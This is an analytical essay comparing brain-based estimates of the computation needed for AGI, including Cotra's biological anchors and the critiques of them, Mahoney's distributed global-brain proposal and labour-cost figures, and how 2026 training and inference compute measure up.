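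10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

This was already feasible in 2020. Training AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

Cotra doubts that anyone could train a transformative model with so little computation. AI systems need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, for example, trained on 400,000 years of play. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution may have prepared for faces, objects and language. When Christiano compared human technologies with their natural counterparts, the human versions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a thousandfold margin, which gives a median of 10^27 FLOP.

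She then ruled out any amount below AlphaStar's and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27, because companies would probably have built such a valuable system already if it took so little compute. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

### A brain-sized neural network

Cotra puts most of her weight on three anchors that take only the brain's size from biology. They estimate how much training a neural network of that size would need, judging by the networks people had already trained:

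training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time in which a model takes in as much data as a person does in one second (three or four words, in the case of text). Cotra assumes that a network designed in 2020 would need about ten times the brain's computing rate, or 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She uses the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that it would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a human brain.

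Cotra estimates the number of training examples from a scaling law, which describes how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size. In a worked example, she uses 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need about 6.5 × 10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter.

That leaves the length of each example, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length and considers her biggest uncertainty. It is roughly how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that runs a company might not find out for years. Cotra covers the possibilities with three anchors:

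| Horizon | Length of one example | Middle of the range | FLOP, from central inputs | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Cotra calculates her medians by sampling the whole range of each input, and they are 2 to 20 times lower than they would be if she used only the central value of each input.

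Short examples are enough for much valuable work. A model can learn to handle customer service calls by predicting what a human agent would say next, or to write code by predicting the next line. The argument for long horizons is that models learn very slowly with the standard training method, so Cotra expects a transformative model to need a better way of learning, which training would have to discover. Animals got theirs from evolution, which tested each design over a generation lasting months or years. If engineers have to do the same, each training example could last as long.

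She also lists ways around the problem. A model could imitate experts, learn from people's approval of actions that will bring benefits later, or learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together.

The result depends heavily on the mix of short and long examples. Suppose a certain share of them last one second, the same share of the remainder last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. Nobody knew what that share should be, but lowering it from 80% to 20% raises the average length of an example from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

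### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the same computing rate but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, which is a much smaller search than one over the brains themselves, and engineers might be able to do something similar. With examples lasting 1 to 32 years, training takes about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

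Cotra was sceptical, because a model like this would perform more than ten million operations per second for each parameter, while ordinary networks running at human speed perform at most about a thousand. As a rough test, she also considered training a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games in an hour. A mouse's genome is about as large as a person's, so if the genome determined the cost, this training would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. She estimated $200 million for an ordinary network. Nobody had built such a model, which suggests that it couldn't be done that cheaply.

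For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Most of these animals were tiny, so she assumes that 10^21 were alive at any time and that each had the computing power of a nematode, a small worm:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Seven billion people would add 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective from Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts this anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but the report's own inputs multiply to 10^41.

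Cotra thinks there is a 90% chance that this amount of computation or less would be enough. AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less computation than evolution used. On her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. Engineers could also use smaller populations and cleaner tests of ability than nature did. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* argues that the bound may be far too low. Cotra herself raises one possible reason, which is that simulating the DNA of animals with very few neurons might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

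### From FLOP to a date

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | more | 10% |

The anchors' medians span 13 orders of magnitude. Under the medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, training would take a billion brain-equivalents about a thousand years. Cotra chose the weights by personal judgement and says others could reasonably choose different ones.

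The date also depends on how fast computation becomes affordable. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The resulting median date was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, with an 8% chance before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100.

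Cotra spent most of her effort on the training requirement and relatively little on these growth rates, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out.

### Yudkowsky's objection

*Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, describes the dispute that followed. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method and expected AI sooner. In a 2021 essay, he argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. He argued that a graph can show the available computing, but people know almost nothing about how much a mind takes, and that is enough to ruin the forecast. His example is Moravec's 2010 date for brain-scale hardware, which Yudkowsky treats as a date for AI itself.

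He also argues that brains and computers use computation too differently for us to estimate what one needs from what the other uses. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true. A builder who understood intelligence well could therefore need less computation than the brain uses, while one who understood it poorly might need far more.

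Cotra's defenders accept much of this. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, writes in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agrees with most of the specific criticisms but thinks the method is useful for setting limits on the date. The anchors don't require AI to work like a brain, and their wide range partly accounts for ignorance. Cotra also allowed for advances in knowledge by assuming that the computing requirement would fall as algorithms improved.

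This is a fair defence of the upper limit, since engineers are unlikely to need more computation than evolution did. It is a much weaker defence of the middle of the range, which determines the date. Yudkowsky objected that nobody knew how much computation a given level of knowledge requires, and the anchors are guesses at that amount.

He also argued, without relying on biology, that if the current approach would take until the 2050s to succeed, researchers would probably find a better one before then.

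### What happened to the forecast

By 2026, the forecast's date in the 2050s looked much too late. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, using a 2025 analysis by John Crox that compared the forecast's assumptions with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

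Physical computation grew somewhat faster than Cotra expected, partly because developers ran training for longer. Her larger mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled each year. This mistake accounts for about three-quarters of the forecast's annual shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude.

Her main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less training computation, so the amount needed had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve directly on a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Alexander says later research suggested the opposite, because progress is faster on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to improve, and AlexNet's task was easy. Cotra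 had warned that she had done "very little research" on this input. She had also capped the total gain from algorithms, at a thousandfold by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor. Algorithms that improved threefold each year would reach that cap in just over six years.

Some critics had noticed the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that he expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used single, fixed growth rates.

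Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy built on Cotra's model. He mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, which he guessed would need 10,000 times as much effective compute. He also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and Crox's corrected inputs moved it to 2030. Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one badly estimated input made the answer wrong.

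Crox's calculation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because his figure of 2030 depends partly on replacing the brain-based training requirement, not only on updating the growth rates. Updating the growth rates moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox then replaced the training requirement, which Davidson had taken mostly from Cotra's anchors. He assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and extrapolated to 100%. This cut the requirement from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32 and brought the central date to 2027–28. The 2030 figure is his average, which allows for slower scenarios.

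Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, remembers changing Cotra's inputs to values he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, people start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo thought that experimenting with the model had instead changed his intuitions.

Alexander defends the anchors by noting that the extreme ones roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. A reply on the forum LessWrong objects that averaging helps when the process that produces the estimates is sound, and that an anchor based mostly on worms should have been a warning that this process was unrealistic. It gives the example of an economist whose forecast allows for both the return of Christ and the arrival of aliens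 with advanced technology, and argues that nobody would trust the middle of that forecast just because the extremes balanced.

The reply also argues that Yudkowsky's new approach has arrived, since recent models have gained a great deal from reasoning at length before they answer. Alexander thinks this change is too small to count. It also resembles Cotra's earlier proposal to chain short steps of reasoning together.

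### What this means for the brain-based figures

Most of what Cotra got right had little to do with brains. She expected developers to keep buying more computation and AI to keep improving as they did. The anchors estimate the total computation needed to train an AGI, and nobody can check that estimate until someone has trained one.

Fast growth also makes the anchors less important. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays AGI by 1.8 years. At 10.7-fold, the delay is about one year, so even the gap between the lifetime and evolution medians adds less than 13 years, if developers can afford to keep up the pace. A model like this can give a reasonable date with a poor anchor, so we would learn little about the brain from its success.

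GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Six years of 10.7-fold growth a year would bring the largest training runs to the equivalent of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is past the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28, yet Alexander was still writing of AGI as something in the future. This is only mild evidence against the lifetime anchor, because Cotra's distribution for it extends far above the median.

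Astral Codex Ten also rules out a horizon of seconds, citing METR, a group that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. By early 2026 AI could do most tasks that take a person seconds and many that take hours, yet it wasn't AGI. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience goes into one training example. Language models do much of their learning by predicting the next word, so if they can complete tasks that take hours, training on short examples may be enough for longer tasks than Cotra expected.

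### The case for a single lifetime

Byrnes thinks Cotra dismissed the lifetime anchor too quickly. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually work out what it is. He doesn't fully believe this, but if it were true, it would answer Cotra's two main objections. The amount of data that current networks need would be irrelevant to a different algorithm, and companies couldn't already have trained a system that nobody knows how to build.

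Byrnes also rejects the thousandfold margin. Carlsmith's figure already describes a computer doing the brain's work, so it includes the inefficiency of human technology. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, running 10^15 FLOP/s takes 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times the brain's power. Multiplying by another thousand because human inventions tend to be less efficient than nature's would count the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes expects the margin to be well below one, because he expects understanding the algorithm to save computation, as he also assumes in his gaming-PC estimate. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine might replace thirty neurons that send a wave of activity round and round.

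On these assumptions, Byrnes gives at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million. Training also needn't take 30 years. AlphaStar's training used 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days at the same speed, if the work could be divided among chips equally well.

The argument about double counting is convincing, but it addresses only one of Cotra's reasons for the margin. A child's 32 years of learning begin with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and engineers would have to reproduce that starting point as well as the learning. Byrnes's scenario also can't give a date, because the date depends on when somebody discovers the algorithm.

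Cannell supports the lifetime measure for a different reason. In 2022 he multiplied computing rate by training time for a selection of animals and AI systems, and found that the results roughly matched their abilities:

| Animal or AI system | Lifetime training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 10^11 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Lizard | 10^19 |
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 5 × 10^20 |
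| Cat | 2 × 10^21 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 |
| VPT (plays Minecraft) | 5 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Human language areas | 10^24 |
| Whole human brain | 10^25 |

Cannell's estimate for a human is ten times Cotra's. He extended the trend in training runs to predict that AI would match human intelligence between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75%.

The order of the animals is hard to dispute, but it is weak evidence for this measure because animals with larger brains generally live longer, so brain size alone would give much the same ranking. Comparing an animal with an AI system, such as a raven with GPT-3, is largely a matter of opinion, since they do different things, such as finding food and writing essays. Cannell also lists the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed 5 × 10^28 operations without learning anything, so the measure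 works only for systems that learn efficiently.

GPT-4 passed Cannell's figure for a human in 2023, with an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but it wasn't AGI. Cannell had said that AGI might need new algorithms as well as more computation, but his ranking leaves algorithms out. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two AI systems trained six years apart with the same number of operations would be in the same row of his table, even though their effective compute would differ about 700-fold.

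## A billion brains on a network: Matt Mahoney's estimate

Matt Mahoney, an American programmer known for his text-compression software, estimated the computing needed to do everybody's work, whereas Cotra and most of the others estimated what it takes to build or run one mind. He concluded that it would take several billion brains' worth of computing, spread over the internet.

Mahoney proposed this network in 2008 and explained how it would work in posts to an online discussion group in July 2011. Most of his numbers come from posts, mainly from April 2008 and February 2019, to the AGI mailing list, where researchers and hobbyists debated such designs.

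### How the network would work

The network consists of many specialist programs, or "peers", which belong to different people and run on different computers, with no central program. Users would see something like an email program without a "to" box. Someone might write that a boiler keeps losing pressure, and the message would pass from peer to peer until it reached a plumber or a program that could answer questions about boilers.

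The hard part is deciding where to send each message. Search engines do this with a central index, which gives an advantage to companies that can afford to copy much of the web. Mahoney wanted to divide the index among the peers. Each would store information about one topic and about peers with similar topics, so a message could move closer to an expert at every step. It would also travel by several routes, so nobody could block it by controlling a few machines. The idea came from his 1998 master's thesis, where he used simulations to show that a distributed index can grow very large and survive failures.

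A small network would not need an index, because every peer could copy every message to all the peers it had addresses for. But if seven billion people each sent 100 messages a day, every peer would receive about eight million messages a second. Mahoney therefore expected peers to specialise as the network grew. He also considered having each peer forward a message to two others at random. He thought this would reach everyone in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, or about 33 doublings for seven billion peers. This method would miss about a fifth of them, because many copies would go to peers that already had the message.

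Peers would judge relevance by estimating mutual information, which is how much one message helps to predict another. A compression program can estimate this. If two texts take up less space when compressed together than separately, they have something in common. Mahoney expected the market to choose between competing AI techniques and didn't insist on this one.

One participant in the 2011 discussion objected that similarity isn't enough, because someone who posts an idea would rather hear from the best experts than get hundreds of similar posts. Mahoney agreed, and relied on reputation to find the experts. Every message would have a date and a digital signature, so peers could learn which authors to trust and which others those authors recommended.

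Reputation would also give people a reason to take part. Mahoney argued that the average piece of information has negative value because reading it takes expensive human time. Peers would therefore favour senders who had been useful before, and a peer with a good reputation could charge advertisers for a prominent place in its rankings. Mahoney compared designing the network to writing the first versions of the web's protocol and page format, which he said took one person six weeks. The owners of the peers would provide the knowledge and the computers, which would account for nearly all the cost.

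### Communication between brains

The peers would exchange messages in ordinary language, which takes very little bandwidth. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second. Christiano estimated long-distance traffic inside one brain at 10^9 bytes per second, nearly 70 million times as much. If seven billion people all spoke at once, the text would total about 10^11 bytes per second, a tenth of the rate at which a single RTX 4090 reads its memory.

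This is why a network of brains could run over home internet connections, as long as each brain, or each specialist, fits on a machine or cluster with fast internal connections. Home connections were far too slow for the volunteers who tried to simulate a single brain across thousands of PCs.

Ed Porter, another member of the mailing list, doubted that the hard part of AGI could be divided up this way. In a December 2007 exchange with Mahoney, he argued that an AGI has to organise huge amounts of knowledge by connecting items stored far apart, and that a network of PCs lacked the bandwidth for this. Mahoney's design avoids the problem only if a narrow specialist can be useful on its own. A plumbing program probably can, but finding a connection between plumbing and chemistry would depend on one peer sending another the right query.

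### Earlier and later global brains

Others had proposed building a mind out of the internet, for different reasons. In 2001 the computer scientist Mark Humphrys described a "World-Wide-Mind" made of programs on many people's servers. He wanted AI researchers to reuse each other's work, which they rarely did because the programs were hard to install and needed incompatible languages and operating systems. If the programs stayed on their authors' servers, other researchers could use them remotely, as they already did with web pages.

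Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, expected the internet to organise itself into an intelligent system with its own large-scale patterns. In *Creating Internet Intelligence*, he described this system as also being a world for digital organisms. He thought the internet of the time already had enough computing power for a system that surpassed human intelligence in many ways.

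A hundred million home computers, each performing 10^9 operations per second, would provide 10^17 operations per second, enough for only about ten human brains at Mahoney's estimate of 10^16 each. Goertzel and Mahoney could both be right, because Goertzel was describing one global system, while Mahoney was counting the machines needed to replace the world's workers.

The philosopher Susan Schneider revived the idea in 2024, arguing that people and AI systems connected through the internet are becoming parts of a global brain. Her argument includes no estimate of the computing this would take, and one can think a network has become a kind of mind without estimating how many brain-equivalents it contains.

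### The computing for each brain

Mahoney's estimate for one brain, from April 2008, is a short multiplication. He assumed 10^15 synapses, each storing one bit, and a response time of 100 milliseconds, which allows ten updates a second:

10^15 synapses × 10 updates per second = 10^16 operations per second

This is ten brain-equivalents, and more than a hundred times the count of synaptic events based on AI Impacts' figures. The estimate is so high because Mahoney used the top of the range for synapses and updated all of them ten times a second, whether or not an impulse had arrived. His synapse count was 10^14 in 2019 and 6 × 10^14 in 2023.

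Mahoney allowed that machines might need less computation than this to do people's jobs. From his work on text compression, he guessed that modelling language would take at least 10^12 bits of memory and about 10^13 operations per second. Assuming the cost of computing kept halving every 18 months to two years, he thought AGI was at least 10 to 15 years away if that guess was right, and 30 years away if there were no shortcuts to simulating the brain. The gap between those dates is about right, since making up a thousandfold difference in computing takes ten halvings of cost, or 15 to 20 years.

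Steve Richfield, another contributor to the list, replied that most synapses do nothing. He had heard that a researcher has to examine about 200 to find one with any effect on the receiving neuron. That would leave 5 × 10^12 working synapses and reduce Mahoney's figure to 5 × 10^13 operations per second. Richfield admitted that he had no written evidence. Most of his numbers came from conversations with the neurophysiologist William Calvin, and he said laboratory scientists wouldn't publish what they couldn't prove. Such evidence is too weak to justify a 200-fold cut. He also thought that working synapses perform precise analogue calculations and need far more than one bit each, which would push the estimate back up.

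According to the psychologist Thomas Landauer, human long-term memory holds only about 10^9 bits. Mahoney pointed out that this is a millionth of what the 10^15 synapses in his estimate could store. He suggested that the brain wastes capacity because its neurons are slow and it has to duplicate the same visual filters many times. Richfield better explained the gap by replying that Mahoney was comparing finished memories with the workspace the brain needs to decide what to remember. Byrnes made much the same correction to his own estimate 16 years later.

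### A quadrillion dollars

In 2013 Mahoney estimated that automating all human labour would cost $1 quadrillion, or $10^15. He later reminded the mailing list that this was the price of several billion human-level intelligences, not of one. Divided among seven billion people, it comes to:

$10^15 ÷ (7 × 10^9) ≈ $143,000 per brain

In 2019 Mahoney put the world's spending on human labour at $87 trillion a year, but that was roughly the world's entire economic output. Workers receive only about half of output, and the rest goes to the owners of businesses, land and machines. If machines did all the work, a quadrillion-dollar investment in them would return 8.7% a year by Mahoney's figure, which is reasonable. Counting only the workers' share lowers the return to between 4% and 5%, before paying for electricity and repairs.

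Seven billion machines is also too many, because that number includes children and retired people, and only about 3.5 billion people work. A machine that runs day and night could do four 40-hour weeks of work each week, so fewer than a billion machines running at human speed could work the same number of hours as all those people.

Mahoney's total leaves little room for hardware. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* uses an older price of about $3 for each billion FLOP/s, and the RTX 4090 offers a more recent comparison:

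| Price of computing | One brain at 10^15 operations per second | One brain at 10^16 (Mahoney) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' older price | $3 million | $30 million |
| RTX 4090 cards at $2,000–4,000 each | about $25,000–50,000 | about $240,000–480,000 |

At the older price, seven billion of Mahoney's brains would have cost about $200 quadrillion, so his total assumed either much cheaper computing or much less of it per worker. Computing has since become cheap enough that a brain at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would fit within the $143,000 per worker that Mahoney's total allows, counting only the cards and assuming they run at full speed on low-precision arithmetic.

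### Collecting what people know

Mahoney (2025) writes in *The Future of AI* that the quadrillion dollars was mostly for collecting a billion bits of knowledge from each person, as fast as people can speak or type, rather than for hardware.

His numbers roughly account for the total. English text contains about one bit of information per character after a program removes everything predictable, so someone speaking at 150 words a minute conveys about 15 bits a second. At that rate, conveying a billion bits takes about 18,500 hours, or just over nine years of full-time work. World output is $87 trillion a year, or about $12,400 per person, so that much time is worth about $115,000 per person, or $800 trillion for everyone.

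This calculation assumes that each person's knowledge is new to the network, but most of it isn't. Billions of people know what a door is, and the network has to learn that only once. If 90% of what each person knows is already available from someone else or in writing, the cost falls to about $80 trillion.

In February 2019, Mahoney cited the speed limit as a reason to doubt that AGI was close, and Goertzel disputed the limit itself. Goertzel pointed out that face-recognition systems had learned from huge collections of photographs at once, without anyone describing faces to them. He said machines would learn by reading the web once they could process language well enough.

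Language models have since learned this way, without their developers having to interview the people who wrote the text. Developers can also copy a trained model, giving a billion copies the same knowledge for little more than the cost of storage. They can spread new learning by training many copies on different data and combining the changes. People can't share knowledge in these ways, so each new plumber has to spend years learning what other plumbers already know.

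Mahoney's argument still has some force for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as where the shut-off valve is in a particular building or which of a firm's customers hates phone calls. A machine that replaces a worker would need such facts, but it could learn many of them on the job, as a new employee does, without anyone having to pay the whole population to talk for nine years. In December 2025 Mahoney wrote that AI had been available for three years without noticeably affecting the job market, which he thinks supports his argument. But that would also happen if the models weren't yet good enough or if employers were slow to reorganise, so it is weak evidence about the cost of collecting knowledge.

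Mahoney never built the network and worked on text prediction instead. He had argued since 1999 that predicting text was all a machine needed to pass the Turing test, in which it has to be mistaken for a person in conversation. In 2000 he wrote what he describes as the first neural-network text compressor fast enough for practical use. Text prediction turned out to be the more important of his two ideas. Companies built large language models by training a single neural network in one place to predict text, using knowledge from millions of people, so they didn't need the distributed index that Mahoney had thought essential.

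### Software and transistors

Mahoney gave two more reasons in 2019 for expecting slow progress. The first was that programmers had written about ten lines of code a day since 1950. He compared human DNA, which holds 6 × 10^9 bits, to a program of 300 million lines. At ten lines a day, that program would take 30 million working days, or 120,000 programmer-years, to write. The cost would be $12 billion at $100,000 a year, about a thousandth of one percent of his quadrillion dollars.

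The true amount might be far smaller. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, had estimated the genetic information behind the brain's ability to learn at only 10^7 bits. At the same rate, that is 500,000 lines of code, or 200 programmer-years. The hard part is finding the right lines. Mahoney estimated that evolution needed 10^50 DNA copying and reading operations to produce the human genome. Cotra's evolution anchor, which counts only the activity of nervous systems, is a billion times lower. Both estimates are relevant only if engineers have to repeat evolution's search.

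His second reason was that transistors had almost stopped shrinking. Clock speeds had stalled at 2 to 3 gigahertz, and he thought transistors couldn't get much smaller than 10 nanometres, the distance between the impurity atoms that make them work. The brain uses about 10^-15 joules per operation, which he said was a million times more energy-efficient than transistors could be. He concluded that AGI would need a new kind of computer that works by moving atoms instead of electrons.

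Chip designers found large gains without making that change. Nvidia's H100, released three years later, uses 700 watts to perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, or 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation. That is about 700 times the brain's figure, rather than a million times. Richfield had been closer in 2008, when he argued that chip architecture had barely developed and that a better one might offer a ten-thousandfold improvement. The gap is much wider for a program that follows the brain's wiring event by event. Based on the Graph 500 record, such a program would need at least 1,000 H100s and 700 kilowatts, about 35,000 times the brain's power.

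Even on the favourable figure of one H100 each, seven billion artificial brains would use 4.9 terawatts, while the world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. At Mahoney's 10^16 operations per second per brain, they would use 49 terawatts. Replacing all human labour at one brain-equivalent per person would therefore require much more efficient chips or a vast expansion of the electricity supply, whatever the machines cost.

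### The intelligence of a civilization

Mahoney's other large number concerns self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes the statistician I. J. Good's classic argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

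In 2019 Mahoney replied that human-level intelligence is the wrong threshold. He thought a machine would need the intelligence of human civilization, "higher by a factor of 7 billion". He took this factor from the number of people alive rather than deriving it. The idea is plausible because nobody could build a modern computer alone. It takes miners, chemists, toolmakers and everyone who feeds and teaches them, and one more human-level mind would add very little to that effort. A LessWrong forum discussion, *AGI won't be a big deal*, takes its title from a similar argument that the world already has six billion general intelligences.

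This claim is separate from the estimate for replacing all labour, although both involve multiplying by the world's population. The labour estimate is the number of machine workers the economy would need if machines did everything, while the threshold is the intelligence a system needs before it can improve itself without outside help. Neither implies that a single human-level system needs a billion brains' worth of computing. Mahoney estimated that one such system would need 10^16 operations per second or less.

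Goertzel called the factor of seven billion an upper bound, and thought that a system designed for self-improvement might need far less. He also accused Mahoney of exaggerating the importance of hardware and underestimating what better algorithms could do. Both men were defending their past choices. Mahoney's post had criticised OpenCog, which had promised in 2011 to reach human-level AGI by 2019–2021, and Goertzel blamed the project's slow progress on a lack of funding. But Goertzel is right that the factor is an upper bound, because most people do not design chips or write AI software. If a million people do, a system that could replace all of them would need only a seven-thousandth of Mahoney's figure. It could buy electricity, raw materials and food for its human staff from the existing economy, as technology companies do now.

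Mahoney had also set out theoretical doubts about self-improvement in 2008. One was that a program cannot output another program with greater algorithmic complexity, which is the length of a program's shortest possible description. This is true, apart from a small constant, for a program that receives no outside information. But complexity isn't the same as capability. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, given an impossible amount of time. A machine could therefore become much better at chess by finding faster methods, without its shortest possible description getting longer.

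He also argued that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already have to be that intelligent. But testing is often easier than producing. A poor chess player can find out which of two programs is stronger by having them play each other. The argument is more convincing for abilities without a clear test, and Mahoney noted that nobody knows how to measure an IQ above 200. He also listed counterarguments, including that people can improve themselves by studying and that adding hardware to an intelligent machine should be straightforward.

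By 2019 Mahoney believed that civilization had already passed the threshold and was improving itself. He said this was why the economy and population were growing faster than exponentially. But he put growth in the world's labour costs at a steady 3–4% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth, and the world's population growth rate has been falling since about 1970.

IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* also describes billions of machine workers, but places them after the invention of human-level machine intelligence rather than treating them as a condition for it. If developers can copy the first AGI, they could assign the first thousand copies to improving chips and algorithms, much as companies now use teams of AI agents for research. Whether a thousand would be enough depends on how well such work divides among many minds and how much of it has to wait for experiments and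 factories, neither of which can be estimated by multiplying by the number of people alive.

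## What the AI systems of 2026 show about the estimates

The leading AI companies now use millions of brain-equivalents of computing, so the brain-based estimates can be compared with real machines. Companies have also started to run thousands of AI agents on one problem, which provides some evidence on Mahoney's claim that self-improvement takes the intelligence of a whole civilization. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

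### Training has passed 500 lifetimes

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's lifetime anchor puts the computation of a human brain from birth to age 32 at 10^24 FLOP, so Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much. It used about 50 times Cannell's higher figure for a human.

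Developers have probably used more compute since. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest run of late 2026 near 5 × 10^27 FLOP. This figure is an extrapolation because companies have mostly stopped publishing their training compute. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the historical record from Epoch AI's database and warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed models may change.

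Grok 4 fell well short of AGI, so one lifetime of computation is not enough with today's methods. This doesn't refute Byrnes's version of the argument, which assumes a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. If he is right, developers are using at least 500 times more computation than they need.

The figure for one training run also leaves out the experiments that come before it. OpenAI's computing grew from about 390,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One H100-equivalent has the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. About half of this computing went to research and training, and half to serving customers. In 2024, most of the research share had gone to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI averaged 900,000 H100-equivalents over 2025 and the research half ran at a third of peak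 speed, it performed about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes. The lifetime anchor similarly leaves out evolution.

### Running a model takes a small part of a brain-equivalent

The companies with the strongest models don't publish their sizes, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 for anyone to download. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes in one step. The other parameters sit in specialised sections of the network, and the model selects only a few sections for each token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

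2 × 3.7 × 10^10 = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token

A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a person speaking at 150 words a minute produces about 3.3 tokens a second.

| Output speed | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of a brain-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 3.3 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 1/4,000 |
| A fast AI service | 100 | 7.4 × 10^12 | 1/135 |

Reading takes about as much arithmetic per token as writing, and agents read a lot. An agent that wrote 100 tokens per second and read ten tokens for each one it wrote would use about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, still less than a tenth of a brain-equivalent. Very long documents take more arithmetic per token, because the model compares each new token with the earlier ones.

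Speech may be the wrong standard for human speed, since a model often writes pages of working for a problem that a person solves mostly in silence. Suppose the model needs to write 50,000 words to match an hour of human thought. That is about 19 tokens a second, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, still far below the brain estimates. A model would need 5 trillion active parameters to use a full brain-equivalent at 100 tokens a second. At speaking speed it would need 1.5 × 10^14 active parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses.

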